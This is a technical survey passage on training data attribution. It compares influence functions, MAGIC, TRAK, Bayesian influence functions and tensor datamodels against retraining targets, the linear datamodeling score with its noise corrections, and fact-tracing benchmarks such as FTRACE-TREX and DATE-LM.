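Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, examined five assumptions to find out which one causes the disagreement with retraining. They found ways around four of them:

- Convexity is unnecessary. If the Hessian is invertible, a minimum of the original loss has a nearby counterpart in the reweighted loss, and the influence formula approximates it.
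- Where the Hessian is not invertible, the calculation can be restricted to directions with clear curvature. Ordinary damping may be too weak: in their ResNet the most negative curvature was about −5, while regularisation was around 0.0001.
- The influence formula ignores the path of training, so nothing guarantees that retraining would reach the nearby minimum. Following the path step by step addresses this.
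- TracIn follows the path but adds up the steps as if they were independent. Schioppa and colleagues derive the missing term, which accounts for the way a change at one step alters all later steps.

The fifth assumption is that a small change in an example's weight causes a proportionally small change in the final parameters. They prove that the distance between the original and reweighted runs is at most

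$$C\epsilon S\,(1+e^{2AS}),$$

where $S$ is the sum of the step sizes so far, and $C$ and $A$ are constants that depend on the loss. The bound allows exponential growth, and the growth was indeed exponential when they gave extra weight to 16 examples and continued training.

To measure the effect on predictions, they reduced the weight of each of 32 training examples in turn and tracked the losses on 16 test examples. They repeated this nine times with different examples. For BERT, a language model fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of film reviews, the correlation between the scores and the changes in loss was high after a few steps but soon fell to around zero. It fell more slowly with plain gradient descent than with Adam, the optimiser used in the main experiment. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation was never high, and for TracIn it peaked at about 0.3 and then declined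 slowly. Differences in seed cannot explain the decline, because they kept the order of the data and other random choices fixed.

The choice of solver could have produced a false negative. The correlations stayed around zero throughout with conjugate gradient, a standard method for the inverse-Hessian calculation. Conjugate gradient assumes that all curvature is positive, and switching to a method without that assumption restored the predictive power.

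Schioppa and colleagues conclude that influence functions predict the effects of only a limited number of fine-tuning steps. They tried to correct wrong predictions by fine-tuning for at most 50 steps on the examples that influence functions identified as influential. For BERT, this worked much better than using random examples with the same label. For the ResNet, relabelling the influential examples improved the success rate by only 2% on average.

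This decline is consistent with the high correlations with the PBRF, even though Bae and colleagues optimised the PBRF for half as many passes through the data as in the original training. The PBRF's penalties keep the model near its starting point, while ordinary training lets it move away.

### Further training as the standard

Wei and colleagues propose a target that uses ordinary training and needs only the finished model and its training data. They continue training with and without an example, take the difference in the query, and average over random orders of the data:

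$$a_i=\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\left[g(\theta^f+\Delta\theta(\mathcal{D}_{-i},\xi))-g(\theta^f+\Delta\theta(\mathcal{D},\xi))\right].$$

Here $g$ is the query, $\theta^f$ is the finished parameters, and $\Delta\theta$ is the change in the parameters caused by further training with random order $\xi$. Approximating the training loss by its slope alone reduces this quantity to a multiple of Grad-Dot. Adding the curvature gives an influence function. The derivation doesn't require the loss to be convex or the finished model to be at a minimum.

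Their experiments covered small fully connected networks on four tabular datasets, a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, and BERT on the film reviews. For each dataset they chose 50 or 100 training examples and averaged over 100 random orders. In practice they subtracted the average result of all the leave-one-out runs, because subtracting the full-data run left a bias on some datasets. They measured agreement by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of scores are proportional.

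Grad-Dot's agreement with the target was among the highest early in further training, but then declined. The agreement of influence functions computed with conjugate gradient or LiSSA held steady or improved, but never reached the first-order methods' peak during the training tested. EK-FAC matched or beat LiSSA on three of the six datasets and did worse on the other three.

The ranking of methods therefore depends on how long training continues, and Wei and colleagues leave open how long is appropriate. The evidence for this pattern also comes mainly from the tabular data. On CIFAR-10 and the film reviews, the methods' similarity to further training was much lower, and they concede that there may be no resemblance at all. Averaging over random orders improved agreement on every dataset, and most of the gain came from the first 10 or 20 runs.

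Wei and colleagues describe their target as the model's sensitivity to an example rather than the example's contribution. Leaving a document out of further training does not undo what the model has already learned from it. A model could learn a fact from a document early in training and later show little sensitivity to that document.

### Changes in the distribution of models

The previous target averages over training noise. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) instead treats each training run as a random draw from a distribution of possible models and measures how deleting an example changes that distribution. The change can be measured by the shift in the mean, the change in variance or the Wasserstein distance, which is how far probability must move to turn one distribution into the other.

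Removing a training example can change a model's behavior without changing its average output. Suppose a model gives an answer a probability of 0.5 in every run, but without one training example it gives 0.1 in half the runs and 0.9 in the other half. The mean is 0.5 either way, so the example has no influence on average, even though deleting it changes every run. In Mlodozeniec and colleagues' one-dimensional regression, deleting the point that most affected the distribution shifted the mean only modestly but sharply increased the variation between runs. Deleting a different point shifted the mean most. They also found MNIST examples that were predicted to have a large effect on the variance and little effect on the mean, and confirmed these predictions by retraining.

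The estimates use unrolled differentiation, which calculates how a change in an example's weight passes through every training step to the final parameters. Applying this derivative to several trained models gives an approximate sample of models trained without the example. On a dataset about the strength of concrete, the predicted distribution was closer than the original to the distribution of retrained models. This is a weak test, because the method only had to beat a prediction of no change.

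Mlodozeniec and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, influence functions approximate unrolled differentiation when training lasts long enough, even if the loss is not convex. This result requires the effect of reweighting to stabilize as training continues. The exponential divergence that Schioppa and colleagues measured suggests that ordinary training may not always meet this condition.

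### Differentiating through the whole run

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) instead holds the training noise fixed by keeping the same starting parameters and data order. The target is therefore how this particular model would have turned out with different training data. The method, also called MAGIC, calculates the exact derivative of the query with respect to every example's weight. It works backwards through training, recovering the model's state at each step and adding up the contributions of the examples used there. The result is still a first-order estimate, but it uses the derivative of the actual training process rather than a formula that assumes the model has reached a minimum.

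The MAGIC paper compared its method with two existing ones, TRAK and EK-FAC, by deleting random subsets of the training data and correlating the predicted losses with those of retrained models. It used the linear datamodeling score, which the next section explains. When 1% of CIFAR-10 was deleted, MAGIC scored 0.96 with a ResNet-9, while existing methods scored about 0.25. With Gemma-2B, a 2-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned with LoRA, MAGIC scored 0.97 and the existing methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC also predicted the sizes of the changes in loss well, though its scores fell as the deleted share rose towards 20%.

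For each query, MAGIC takes about three to five times as much computation as training the model. A single CIFAR-10 query took 15 minutes on one GPU with MAGIC, and TRAK and EK-FAC were 20 to 100 times slower. But the computation they need hardly grows with more queries, while a thousand queries with MAGIC would take as much as 3,000 to 5,000 training runs. Retraining once without a chosen set of documents shows the effect of that deletion on every query, so MAGIC is most useful for comparing many possible deletions on a few queries.

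The scores show that a first-order estimate can be accurate for neural networks when the deleted share is small. Assuming linearity in the data weights is therefore not the main obstacle when 1% of the data is deleted, at least if training is smooth, meaning that small changes in those weights do not cause erratic changes in the derivative. Many standard training procedures are not smooth. Ilyas and Engstrom found that a few hundred initial training steps can fix this, but the method then cannot attribute anything to the data used in those steps. Their results also limit the conclusion that Schioppa and colleagues drew, because a derivative through the whole run can still predict the outcome even though scores from one checkpoint become less predictive as training continues.

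Approximation error in the older methods may not explain the whole difference between 0.25 and 0.96. Ilyas and Engstrom describe existing methods as predicting the average behaviour of newly trained models, but their test uses one fixed run. Even a perfect predictor of the average would score only 0.25 if the average effect explained about 6% of the variation between the retrained models. K and Søgaard found weak agreement between seeds for single deletions, so such a low share is possible, although deleting hundreds of examples at once may give more consistent effects. Averaging MAGIC's predictions over many seeds, and comparing all the methods with equally averaged retraining results, would separate approximation error from the effect of the different definition.

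The comparison also shows that whether the warm-start, proximity and non-convergence gaps in the five-part decomposition count as errors depends on the aim. They are errors for someone who wants to predict the result of retraining, and MAGIC avoids them by following the training run itself. If the aim is to describe a small change to the finished model, the gaps only reflect the difference between that question and the question of what retraining would produce.

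### Choosing a target

The right target depends on the decision that someone wants to make with the scores.

| Practical question | Suitable target |
|---|---|
| How will the next model behave if we train it without this supplier's documents? | Retraining from scratch, averaged over seeds |
| Will deleting these data make results vary more between training runs? | The distribution of retrained models |
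| Would this particular model have given the same answer without these data? | Retraining with the same starting parameters and data order |
| How sensitive is a downloaded model to an example if training continues? | Further training with and without the example |
| Does a new algorithm calculate local influence accurately? | The PBRF |

A developer planning to delete data before the next training run still needs evidence from retraining, even if an influence method matches the PBRF almost perfectly. The developer can use the scores to choose a few promising deletions, then retrain without those examples to measure the effect.

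## Testing against retraining on random subsets

Retraining without one example is poor evidence about the effect of removing thousands at once, as a developer might by dropping a supplier's documents. Park and colleagues therefore proposed a test with larger changes. They train models on many random subsets of the data and check whether the attribution scores predict which subsets give the query a high value. The rank correlation between the predictions and the results is the linear datamodeling score (LDS), now the most common measure of the counterfactual claim.

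### How the score works

1. Draw many random subsets of the training data, all of the same size. Park and colleagues drew 100, each containing half of the data.
2. Train several models on each subset with different random seeds, and average the query's value over them. Park and colleagues trained five per subset.
3. Predict the result for each subset by adding up the attribution scores of the examples in it.
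4. Compute Spearman's correlation between the predicted and actual results, and average it over many queries. Park and colleagues used 2,000.

For one query and $M$ subsets, the score is

$$\mathrm{LDS}=\mathrm{Spearman}\Big(\big\{\textstyle\sum_{i\in S_j}a_i\big\}_{j=1}^{M},\ \big\{\bar f(S_j)\big\}_{j=1}^{M}\Big),$$

where $a_i$ is the attribution score of example $i$ and $\bar f(S_j)$ is the query's average value in models trained on subset $S_j$. *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) describes a version that measures the change from a model trained on all the data. This gives the same ranking, because it subtracts the same number from every result.

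Suppose that four examples have scores of 3, 1, 0 and −1. They form six subsets of two.

| Examples in the subset | Sum of scores | Predicted rank | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 and 4 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 and 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 and 4 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 and 4 | −1 | 6 | 6 |

The retrained models match the predicted order except that two neighbouring subsets swap places. Two ranks are each wrong by one, so Spearman's correlation is $1-\frac{6\times 2}{6\times 35}=0.943$.

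The LDS depends only on the order of the sums. Adding 5 to every score would add 10 to every sum and leave the LDS at 0.943, even though all four examples would then appear to raise the query's value. So when the subsets are the same size, the LDS cannot show whether an example helps or harms.

Leaving out half of the data is a much larger change than the tiny change in weight that influence functions assume, but it makes the effects easier to detect. If each subset contains a fraction $\alpha$ of the data, the variance of the summed scores is proportional to $\alpha(1-\alpha)$. This factor is 0.25 for half-size subsets and 0.0099 for subsets that leave out 1%. With the same training noise, the variance of the noise relative to that of the effects would be about 25 times as large in the 1% test.

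The test also uses retraining efficiently. Researchers can reuse Park and colleagues' 500 models for every query and every attribution method, whereas a leave-one-out run measures the effect of only one training example.

### The results for TRAK and influence functions

In 2023, Park and colleagues used the LDS to compare TRAK with earlier methods. They tested a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 and on a two-class subset of it, a ResNet-18 on ImageNet, and BERT fine-tuned on QNLI, the task of deciding whether a sentence answers a question. Influence functions performed much worse than TRAK, both in Koh and Liang's form and in a later variant that approximates the Hessian differently. Representation similarity and gradient agreement made no meaningful predictions in the larger neural networks.

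TRAK's closest competitor was the datamodel, which obtains its scores from retraining instead of gradients. It fits a regression that predicts the query's value from a list of which examples each subset contains:

$$\min_{\beta}\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big(\beta^{\top}\mathbf{1}_{S_j}-f(S_j)\big)^2+\kappa\lVert\beta\rVert_1 .$$

Here $\mathbf{1}_{S_j}$ has a 1 for every example in the subset and a 0 for every other example, and the last term pushes small scores to zero. This regression fits almost exactly what the LDS measures, so Park and colleagues treat the datamodel as a kind of oracle. Fitting it may require tens or hundreds of thousands of trained models. TRAK had similar scores with, on average, less than a hundredth of the computation.

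TRAK is closely related to influence functions, so these results compare particular ways of estimating influence and are not evidence against influence functions in general. Park and colleagues note that TRAK's score for a single model equals the score from an influence function that uses the Gauss-Newton matrix in place of the Hessian. TRAK also projects gradients, averages over models, and sets scores below a threshold to zero. Park and colleagues chose that threshold by maximising the LDS, the same measure used to compare the methods.

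*Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) reports a more favourable result. EK-FAC influence functions averaged over ten models had an LDS of 0.464 on GPT-2 (124 million parameters) fine-tuned on WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia text. This is moderate predictive power on a small language model, but the task is different, so the score can't be compared directly with the 2023 scores.

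### How training noise lowers the score

Averaging over five seeds reduces training noise but does not remove it. Vary and colleagues calculate how much the remaining noise lowers the correlation. Noise that is unrelated to the attribution scores does not change their covariance with the results, but it makes the results vary more. If $\rho$ is the Pearson correlation with the true average results, the expected measurement is

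$$\rho_{\text{measured}}=\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}},$$

where $R$ is the number of seeds per subset. The ratio $\lambda$ is the variance between seeds on the same subset, divided by the variance of the true average results between subsets.

Vary and colleagues estimated $\lambda$ for each query on three tasks. The table uses the median values to show what a true correlation of 0.50 would look like.

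| Task | Median $\lambda$ | One seed | Five seeds | Twenty seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-9 | 3.43 | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| QNLI, BERT | 0.19 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| WikiText-2, GPT-2 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.50 |

With five seeds, even perfect scores would have a correlation of only 0.77 on CIFAR-10. The method is as accurate there as on the text dataset QNLI, even though its measured correlation is lower (0.39 versus 0.49). The two language models are less noisy than the CIFAR-10 models, probably because they start from a fixed pretrained model rather than from random parameters.

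Vary and colleagues estimate the noise from seeds and subtract it. They compute the variance between seeds within each subset, average it over the subsets, and divide by $R$, the number of seeds per subset. Subtracting this from the variance of the subset averages gives an estimate of the variance of the true average results. Two seeds per subset are enough for the estimate. On CIFAR-10, with the true variance scaled to 1, five-seed averages have a variance of 1.686, and the correction removes the extra 0.686.

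Without the correction, a fixed budget has to be split between more seeds, which reduce the bias, and more subsets, which make the correlation more precise. Vary and colleagues prove that if the number of seeds grows with the budget in the best proportion, the error shrinks at least as fast as $N^{-1/3}$, where $N$ is the total number of training runs. With the correction, the rate is $N^{-1/2}$. At these rates, halving the error takes eight times as many runs without the correction and four times as many with it. In practice, using two seeds per subset, they could estimate the usual five-seed LDS to the same accuracy with two to five times fewer training runs.

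The formula applies to Pearson's correlation, but the LDS uses Spearman's. Vary and colleagues convert one to the other by assuming the predictions and results follow a joint normal distribution. Across 220 combinations of task, method and number of seeds, the average LDS differed from the value expected under this assumption by less than 0.006. However, the distributions on QNLI and WikiText-2 were not exactly normal.

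For a given query, the noise reduces every method's correlation by the same factor. It can make all methods look bad, but is unlikely to explain why influence functions scored lower than TRAK on the same retrained models. Correcting for the noise matters most when judging whether a score is low in absolute terms and when comparing scores between datasets.

### Bias from too few subsets

Spearman's correlation is also slightly too low on average when researchers test few subsets. With $M$ subsets, the bias is $3(\tau-\rho_s)/(M+1)$, where $\rho_s$ is the true Spearman correlation and $\tau$ is the true Kendall correlation. Kendall's correlation is the share of pairs of subsets in the right order minus the share in the wrong order.

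For normally distributed data with a Pearson correlation of 0.50, Spearman's $\rho_s$ is 0.483 and Kendall's $\tau$ is 0.333. The expected measured rank correlation is 0.393 with 4 subsets, 0.469 with 32 and 0.478 with 100. The bias is small at 100 subsets, but averaging over 2,000 queries does not reduce it, because it lowers the positive correlations rather than raising some and lowering others.

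Vary and colleagues remove it with an estimator that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1948:

$$\hat\rho_{\text{unbiased}}=\frac{(M+1)\hat\rho_s-3\hat\tau}{M-2}.$$

In the example with six subsets, 14 of the 15 pairs are in the right order, so Kendall's correlation is 13/15. If the six subsets were a random sample from a much larger number, the corrected estimate would be $(7\times 0.943-3\times 0.867)/4=1$. The estimator is right only on average, so an estimate of 1 from one sample would not prove that the scores were perfect.

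On CIFAR-10, 32 subsets with the correction estimated the score as accurately as 96 without it, using the score from 300 subsets as the reference. With 4 subsets, the typical error was 3.2%. That experiment averaged over 2,000 queries and used 40 seeds per subset, so the 4 subsets required 160 training runs. The correction also reduced the error when Vary and colleagues used five seeds.

### Averaging over different numbers of models

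Attribution scores also vary between training runs, so researchers often average them over several models. This improves the LDS, but it can make a comparison unfair if one method averages over more models than another.

The effect follows the same kind of formula as training noise. The correlation is approximately $r_\infty/\sqrt{1+c/E}$, where $c$ is the ratio of noise to signal in the attribution scores, $E$ is the number of separate estimates averaged, and $r_\infty$ is the limit of the correlation as $E$ grows. If $c$ is 4 and the limit is 0.50, the same method would score 0.22 with one model and 0.42 with ten. A paper that compared these scores as if they came from different methods would report a large improvement in the method when only the number of models had changed.

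Vary and colleagues use the formula to predict the score of a large average from the score of a small one. Two estimates were usually enough, and the predictions were within 0.008 of the measured scores. The single-model version of TRAK was noisier and needed five estimates on CIFAR-10. Researchers can therefore compare methods using the same number of models for each, without computing every large average.

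The number of models in an average is easy to miscount. A TRAK estimate may already combine 10 or 20 models, so averaging five estimates of 20 models each requires 100 trained models. Park and colleagues avoided this by plotting each method's score against the total number of trained models it used, and TRAK still had the best trade-off between score and number of models.

Scores are also comparable only if the retraining was done the same way. MAGIC's high scores, for example, come from removing small parts of the training set and retraining with a fixed seed, so they are not comparable with scores for half-size subsets averaged over seeds.

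### Damping and other settings

A method can also score badly because nobody tuned its settings. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution*, varied the settings of six methods on MNIST, a two-class subset of CIFAR-10 and WikiText-2. They computed each LDS from 50 retrained models.

For influence functions computed with conjugate gradient, raising the damping from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the LDS. Many of the differences between methods that papers report as progress are no larger than this. The best settings also changed from task to task. Scores computed from a model trained for 5 passes through the data worked best on MNIST but poorly on CIFAR-10, and more training sometimes lowered the LDS for reasons that Wang and colleagues could not explain.

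The effect of one setting can depend on another. Park and colleagues found, surprisingly, that keeping more dimensions in TRAK's random projection could lower the LDS. Wang and colleagues attribute this to TRAK's default of zero damping. More dimensions make the curvature matrix harder to invert stably, so the scores become unreliable without damping. Once they tuned the damping, more dimensions gave better scores.

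Tuning is unusually expensive here, because measuring the LDS requires retraining. Wang and colleagues therefore derived a way to choose the damping from the finished model alone. For damping $\delta$, query gradient $g$, and a matrix $F$ that averages the products of each training gradient with itself, they compute

$$t_k=g^{\top}(F+\delta I)^{-k}Fg,\qquad \xi=\frac{t_2}{\sqrt{t_1t_3}}.$$

The value of $\xi$ is close to 1 when the damping is much larger than the curvature, which makes the method behave almost like gradient similarity. It is lower when the damping is small and the curvature differs greatly between directions. Wang and colleagues choose the damping that brings the average $\xi$ over some test queries closest to 0.5, a target they found by experiment.

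The study tested the rule in six settings, from logistic regression to a model that generates music. For both TRAK and an influence function that used $F$ as the Hessian, the rule gave much better scores than no damping, and often scores close to the best available. Fixed rules based on the spread of curvature values worked in only some settings. The theory behind the rule needs assumptions that do not always hold. The study did not include EK-FAC, so it doesn't show how much tuning would change EK-FAC's scores.

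### Bayesian influence functions

A recent method avoids the inverse Hessian altogether. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, start from the finished model and make many small, noisy training steps around it. At each step they record the loss on every training example and on the query. The influence of example $i$ is then

$$\mathrm{BIF}(z_i,f)=-\mathrm{Cov}\big(L(z_i,\theta),f(\theta)\big),$$

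where the covariance is over the sampled parameters $\theta$. If the changes that lower the loss on a training example also tend to lower the loss on the query, giving the example more weight should lower the query's loss too.

A penalty keeps the samples near the trained model, much as damping does in the classical formula. Kreer and colleagues show that the damped influence function is the first-order approximation of their influence measure, which also includes higher-order effects. Their method works with any differentiable architecture, whereas EK-FAC works only with certain types of layer.

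The amount of computation required depends on the number of queries. EK-FAC needs a compute-heavy preparation step, which grows with the cube of a layer's width, but it can then reuse the result for every query. The Bayesian method has no such step, but it has to compute the loss on all the chosen training examples and queries at every sample, so it is better suited to a few queries or to measuring the influence of individual tokens.

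Kreer and colleagues judge the method by the LDS and report state-of-the-art predictions of retraining, though they also say, more modestly, that it matches the best classical influence functions. They found that its LDS was stable across a wide range of settings and that EK-FAC worked well with its defaults, so untuned damping is a less likely explanation for their results. They acknowledge that sampling may be biased in neural networks and that they have no rigorous way to choose the penalty strength, which is part of the definition of the quantity they estimate. Every sample stays near one finished model, so the sampling does not average out differences between training runs. A fair comparison with averaged EK-FAC or TRAK scores has to allow for this.

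### Effects that do not add up

The LDS test predicts a subset's result by adding up the scores of the examples in it. This assumes that an example contributes the same amount whatever else the model trains on, which is false when examples repeat each other or are useful only together.

Retraining on random subsets handles repeated documents better than leave-one-out retraining does. If two identical documents state a fact, a random half of the data omits both about a quarter of the time, so the test can detect that they matter. But no pair of individual scores, added together, can match their effect exactly, because the second copy adds nothing when the first is present.

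For example, suppose that a model knows a fact if the subset contains at least one of $k$ documents, and that each document is included independently with probability one half. The Pearson correlation is then at most $\sqrt{k/(2^k-1)}$ for any set of individual scores.

| Documents that state the fact | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest possible correlation | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

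If ten documents contain the fact, only one subset in 1,024 omits all of them, so a test with 100 subsets would usually include no such subset. Real models learn more gradually than this, and further copies of the fact may still make them more confident, so this limitation is usually less severe.

Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, fit a datamodel that allows for such combinations. One version predicts the result as a sum of products,

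$$\hat v=\sum_{r}\prod_{j}(\alpha_{rj}+\beta_{rj}z_j),$$

where $z_j$ is 1 if the subset contains group $j$ of the training data and 0 otherwise. Two identical documents need only two products, since the result is $1-(1-z_1)(1-z_2)$.

The first experiment used a task with strong interactions, in which small transformers had to combine several learned steps. Some of the 24 groups of training data taught the same step, while others taught different steps that were useful only together. When the number of observed subsets doubled from 512 to 1,024, the normalised squared error of an additive datamodel fell only from 0.687 to 0.669, while that of a tensor datamodel fell from 0.188 to 0.071. More retraining therefore could not make up for the additive model's inability to represent interactions.

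The difference was smaller on a task that was not built around such interactions. For Qwen2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned on different combinations of facts about sport and music, the additive datamodel explained 57.9% of the variance in unseen results and the tensor model explained 66.8%. These averages varied by several percentage points depending on how the data was split. On other tasks, the best datamodel depended on the number of subsets observed, and simpler models sometimes did best.

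Heidari and colleagues tested an additive datamodel, not influence functions. The datamodel learned its scores directly from retraining results, so its errors show a limit of adding up fixed scores, however accurate the method that produced them. Recomputing influence scores for every subset could avoid this limit, but it would require training a new model each time, and avoiding retraining is the main advantage of influence functions.

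### The few examples at the top

People who use attribution often read or remove only the highest-scoring examples, and testing on random subsets gives weak evidence about those. Suppose a dataset has 50,000 examples, their effects add up exactly, and there is no training noise. Ten of the examples each change the query by 10 units, and the effects of the rest average zero with a standard deviation of 1.

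The top ten examples account for about 2% of the variance between random subsets. A method that scored all ten as zero and every other example correctly would have a correlation of 0.99, while one that found exactly those ten and scored the rest as zero would have a correlation of 0.14, even though it would be far more useful for choosing which ten documents to inspect. The top examples account for more of the variance when only a few examples affect the query, and Park and colleagues cite evidence that this is common in neural networks.

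The brittleness test directly checks the examples a method ranks highest. As *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) describes it, researchers remove the highest-scoring examples and count how many they must remove before the model's prediction for a given input flips. A lower count means the method found examples with more effect on the prediction. The test takes more compute per comparison than the LDS because each method removes different examples for each query and needs its own retrained models, while the LDS can use the same collection of retrained models for all methods and queries.

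Even the LDS can take too much compute for large models. *Concept-TRAK* (2025), which concerns image generators, estimates that training a minimally useful text-to-image model takes about 8 GPU-days, so the 64 or more models in a typical LDS test would take over 500. The paper also objects that when many training images share an attribute, removing some of them may have little effect until enough are gone, and the effect then rises sharply. It instead checks whether the highest-scoring images contain the relevant concept. This requires no retraining, but it doesn't test whether removing those images from the training data would change the model's output.

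## Testing by tracing facts to the documents that state them

Fact tracing tests whether an attribution method can find the training documents that state or support a fact a language model produces. The method ranks the training documents for each fact, and researchers compare the ranking with a list of correct documents. Fact tracing requires no retraining, so it can be used on much larger models than the linear datamodeling score can. It tests the relevance claim directly, but it is evidence for the counterfactual claim only if the model learned each fact from the documents that state it.

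Two common measures are recall at $k$ and mean reciprocal rank (MRR). Recall at $k$ is the share of a fact's correct documents that appear among the top $k$. MRR is the average, over all facts, of one divided by the rank of the first correct document. If a fact has three correct documents and a method ranks them 2nd, 5th and 40th, its recall at 10 is 2/3 and its reciprocal rank is 1/2. MRR suits someone who needs a single source to check, but it ignores every correct document after the first, so recall is better for finding every source.

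### Keyword search wins the first tests

In *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) built FTRACE-TREX, a benchmark that many later tests reuse. Its queries are 31,479 facts written as sentences with a blank to fill. The training corpus has about 1.56 million examples made from sentences in encyclopedia abstracts and annotated with the facts they state. They included the search method BM25 to find out how well fact tracing works without access to the model, and it beat the gradient method they tested.

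Akyürek and colleagues tested TracIn. They did not run influence functions on this task because doing so took too much computation, even with Koh and Liang's approximations. Their result is therefore evidence about TracIn, not about influence functions.

Jiao and colleagues later tested more methods, including EK-FAC, on a smaller version of the benchmark. It had 285 facts and a training set of 6,708 examples, ten of which supported each fact. The table shows recall at 50.

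| Method | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.780 | 0.858 | 0.866 |
| Representation similarity | 0.120 | 0.450 | 0.370 |
| Grad-Sim | 0.226 | 0.129 | 0.257 |
| Grad-Dot | 0.113 | 0.049 | 0.013 |
| EK-FAC | 0.132 | 0.087 | – |

A random ranking would score about 0.007, so Grad-Dot was close to chance on the largest model. EK-FAC did little better than Grad-Dot, and it needed too much compute to run on the 8-billion-parameter model.

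Retraining gave the opposite order. Jiao and colleagues removed the ten highest-ranked examples and retrained, using LESS, a method based on gradient similarity, to represent the attribution methods. LESS found far fewer of the documents that state the facts than BM25 did, with a recall of only 0.174 on Pythia-1B. But the examples it found mattered more to the model's answers. After retraining without them, Pythia-1B answered 37% of the facts correctly, compared with 49% after retraining without BM25's choices. The order was the same on both Llama models.

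### Stating a fact and changing a prediction

Chang and colleagues found the same split at pretraining scale. Retraining was not feasible at that scale, so they used tail-patching, a test that needs less compute. It trains the model for one additional step on a retrieved passage and measures how much the probability of the correct answer rises. The table shows the average increase over the highest-ranked passages.

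| Passages averaged | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | +0.81% | +0.59% | +0.50% | +0.41% |
| TrackStar | +1.90% | +1.40% | +1.18% | +0.90% |

TrackStar's passages raised the probability more than twice as much as BM25's, and also more than the sentences annotated as stating the fact. A passage that does not state a fact can therefore be a more effective training example for it than one that does.

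TrackStar does not always have this advantage. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) trained a small GPT-2-style model on encyclopedia text and traced whole sentences it generated. One training step on BM25's top passage changed a sentence's likelihood by 159% on average, compared with 3.9% for TrackStar's top passage and 1.6% for a random one.

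These results do not directly contradict those of Chang and colleagues, because the tests differ. Berdoz and colleagues counted decreases in likelihood as well as increases, used 25 queries, and ran TrackStar without its query-specific curvature correction. A generated sentence may also share long phrases with a training passage, which helps keyword search. Still, their results show that keyword search can find passages with large effects, at least in a small model.

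### When the model already knows the fact

Training on the same document can affect different models differently, even though the facts it states don't change. Chang and colleagues compared facts their model already predicted correctly with facts it got wrong. TrackStar's recall at 10 was almost the same for the two groups, at 0.489 and 0.515, but the tail-patch score was +0.69% for the known facts and +1.42% for the others.

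Training on a document that states a fact raises the probability of the correct answer less when the model already knows the fact. Let $p$ be that probability and $s=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ its log-odds. With the usual cross-entropy loss, $-\log p$, one gradient step on the document raises $s$ in proportion to $1-p$. Suppose the step raises $s$ by $0.2(1-p)$. If the model starts at $p=0.5$, the step raises $p$ by 2.5 percentage points. At $p=0.99$, the same step raises it by 0.002 points, over a thousand times less.

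Tail-patching measures what the model would learn from reading a document once more, so it can give a low score to a document that taught the model the fact. If the document helped raise $p$ to 0.99, for example, another reading can add little. To find out whether the document taught the model the fact, researchers have to train without it. Even then, removing it may have no effect if other documents state the same fact.

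Park and colleagues call the search for supporting documents "fact tracing" and the search for documents that cause an output "behaviour tracing". A reader checking a model's answer needs a document that states the fact, and BM25 may be enough to find one, but a developer who wants the model to stop giving that answer needs the documents that cause it.

### Breaking the word overlap

Jiao and colleagues argue that benchmarks such as FTRACE-TREX favour BM25 because the supporting documents share words with the query. Their DATE-LM benchmark therefore includes a version of the task that breaks this overlap. They chose 20 pairs of entities, such as Italy and Canada, found the training examples whose answer was the first entity, and replaced it with the second in half of them. One altered example states that the cheese caciocavallo was created in Canada.

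The test uses new questions to which the fine-tuned model consistently gave the replacement answer, such as completing a sentence about where Pietro Ferrero died with "Canada" instead of "Italy". The task is to find the altered training examples responsible.

| Method | Pythia-1B: recall at 50 | Pythia-1B: MRR | Llama-3.2-1B: recall at 50 | Llama-3.1-8B: recall at 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.305 | 0.771 | 0.236 | 0.313 |
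| Representation similarity | 0.376 | 0.790 | 0.552 | 0.625 |
| EK-FAC | 0.465 | 0.766 | 0.485 | – |
| Grad-Dot | 0.466 | 0.768 | 0.465 | 0.226 |
| Grad-Sim | 0.493 | 0.836 | 0.584 | 0.626 |

BM25 now has the lowest recall on the two smaller models. Jiao and colleagues consider this a fairer comparison, because a method can no longer succeed by matching names. But the change also affects what the test measures. In this example, the correct documents teach the model to replace Italy with Canada, so finding them is behaviour tracing. A sentence about cheese, for instance, does not state where Pietro Ferrero died. BM25 can match little except the word "Canada", which also appears in unaltered examples whose correct answer is Canada. Its low recall shows that keyword search is poor at tracing a learned substitution, but is little evidence of how well it finds documents that state a fact.

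Using the Hessian or gradients also did not consistently improve results. EK-FAC's recall was almost identical to Grad-Dot's on Pythia-1B. Representation similarity, which uses no gradients, beat EK-FAC on Llama-3.2-1B and matched Grad-Sim on Llama-3.1-8B. BM25 had a slightly higher MRR than EK-FAC on Pythia-1B, so it was about as good at finding a first altered example, but it found fewer of the rest.

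The Pythia-1B figures probably rest on only about 25 questions. Judging by the sizes Jiao and colleagues report, the validation set had about 275 questions, and the model gave the replacement for 9.1% of them. The gap of 0.09 between EK-FAC and representation similarity could easily change with a different 25 questions.

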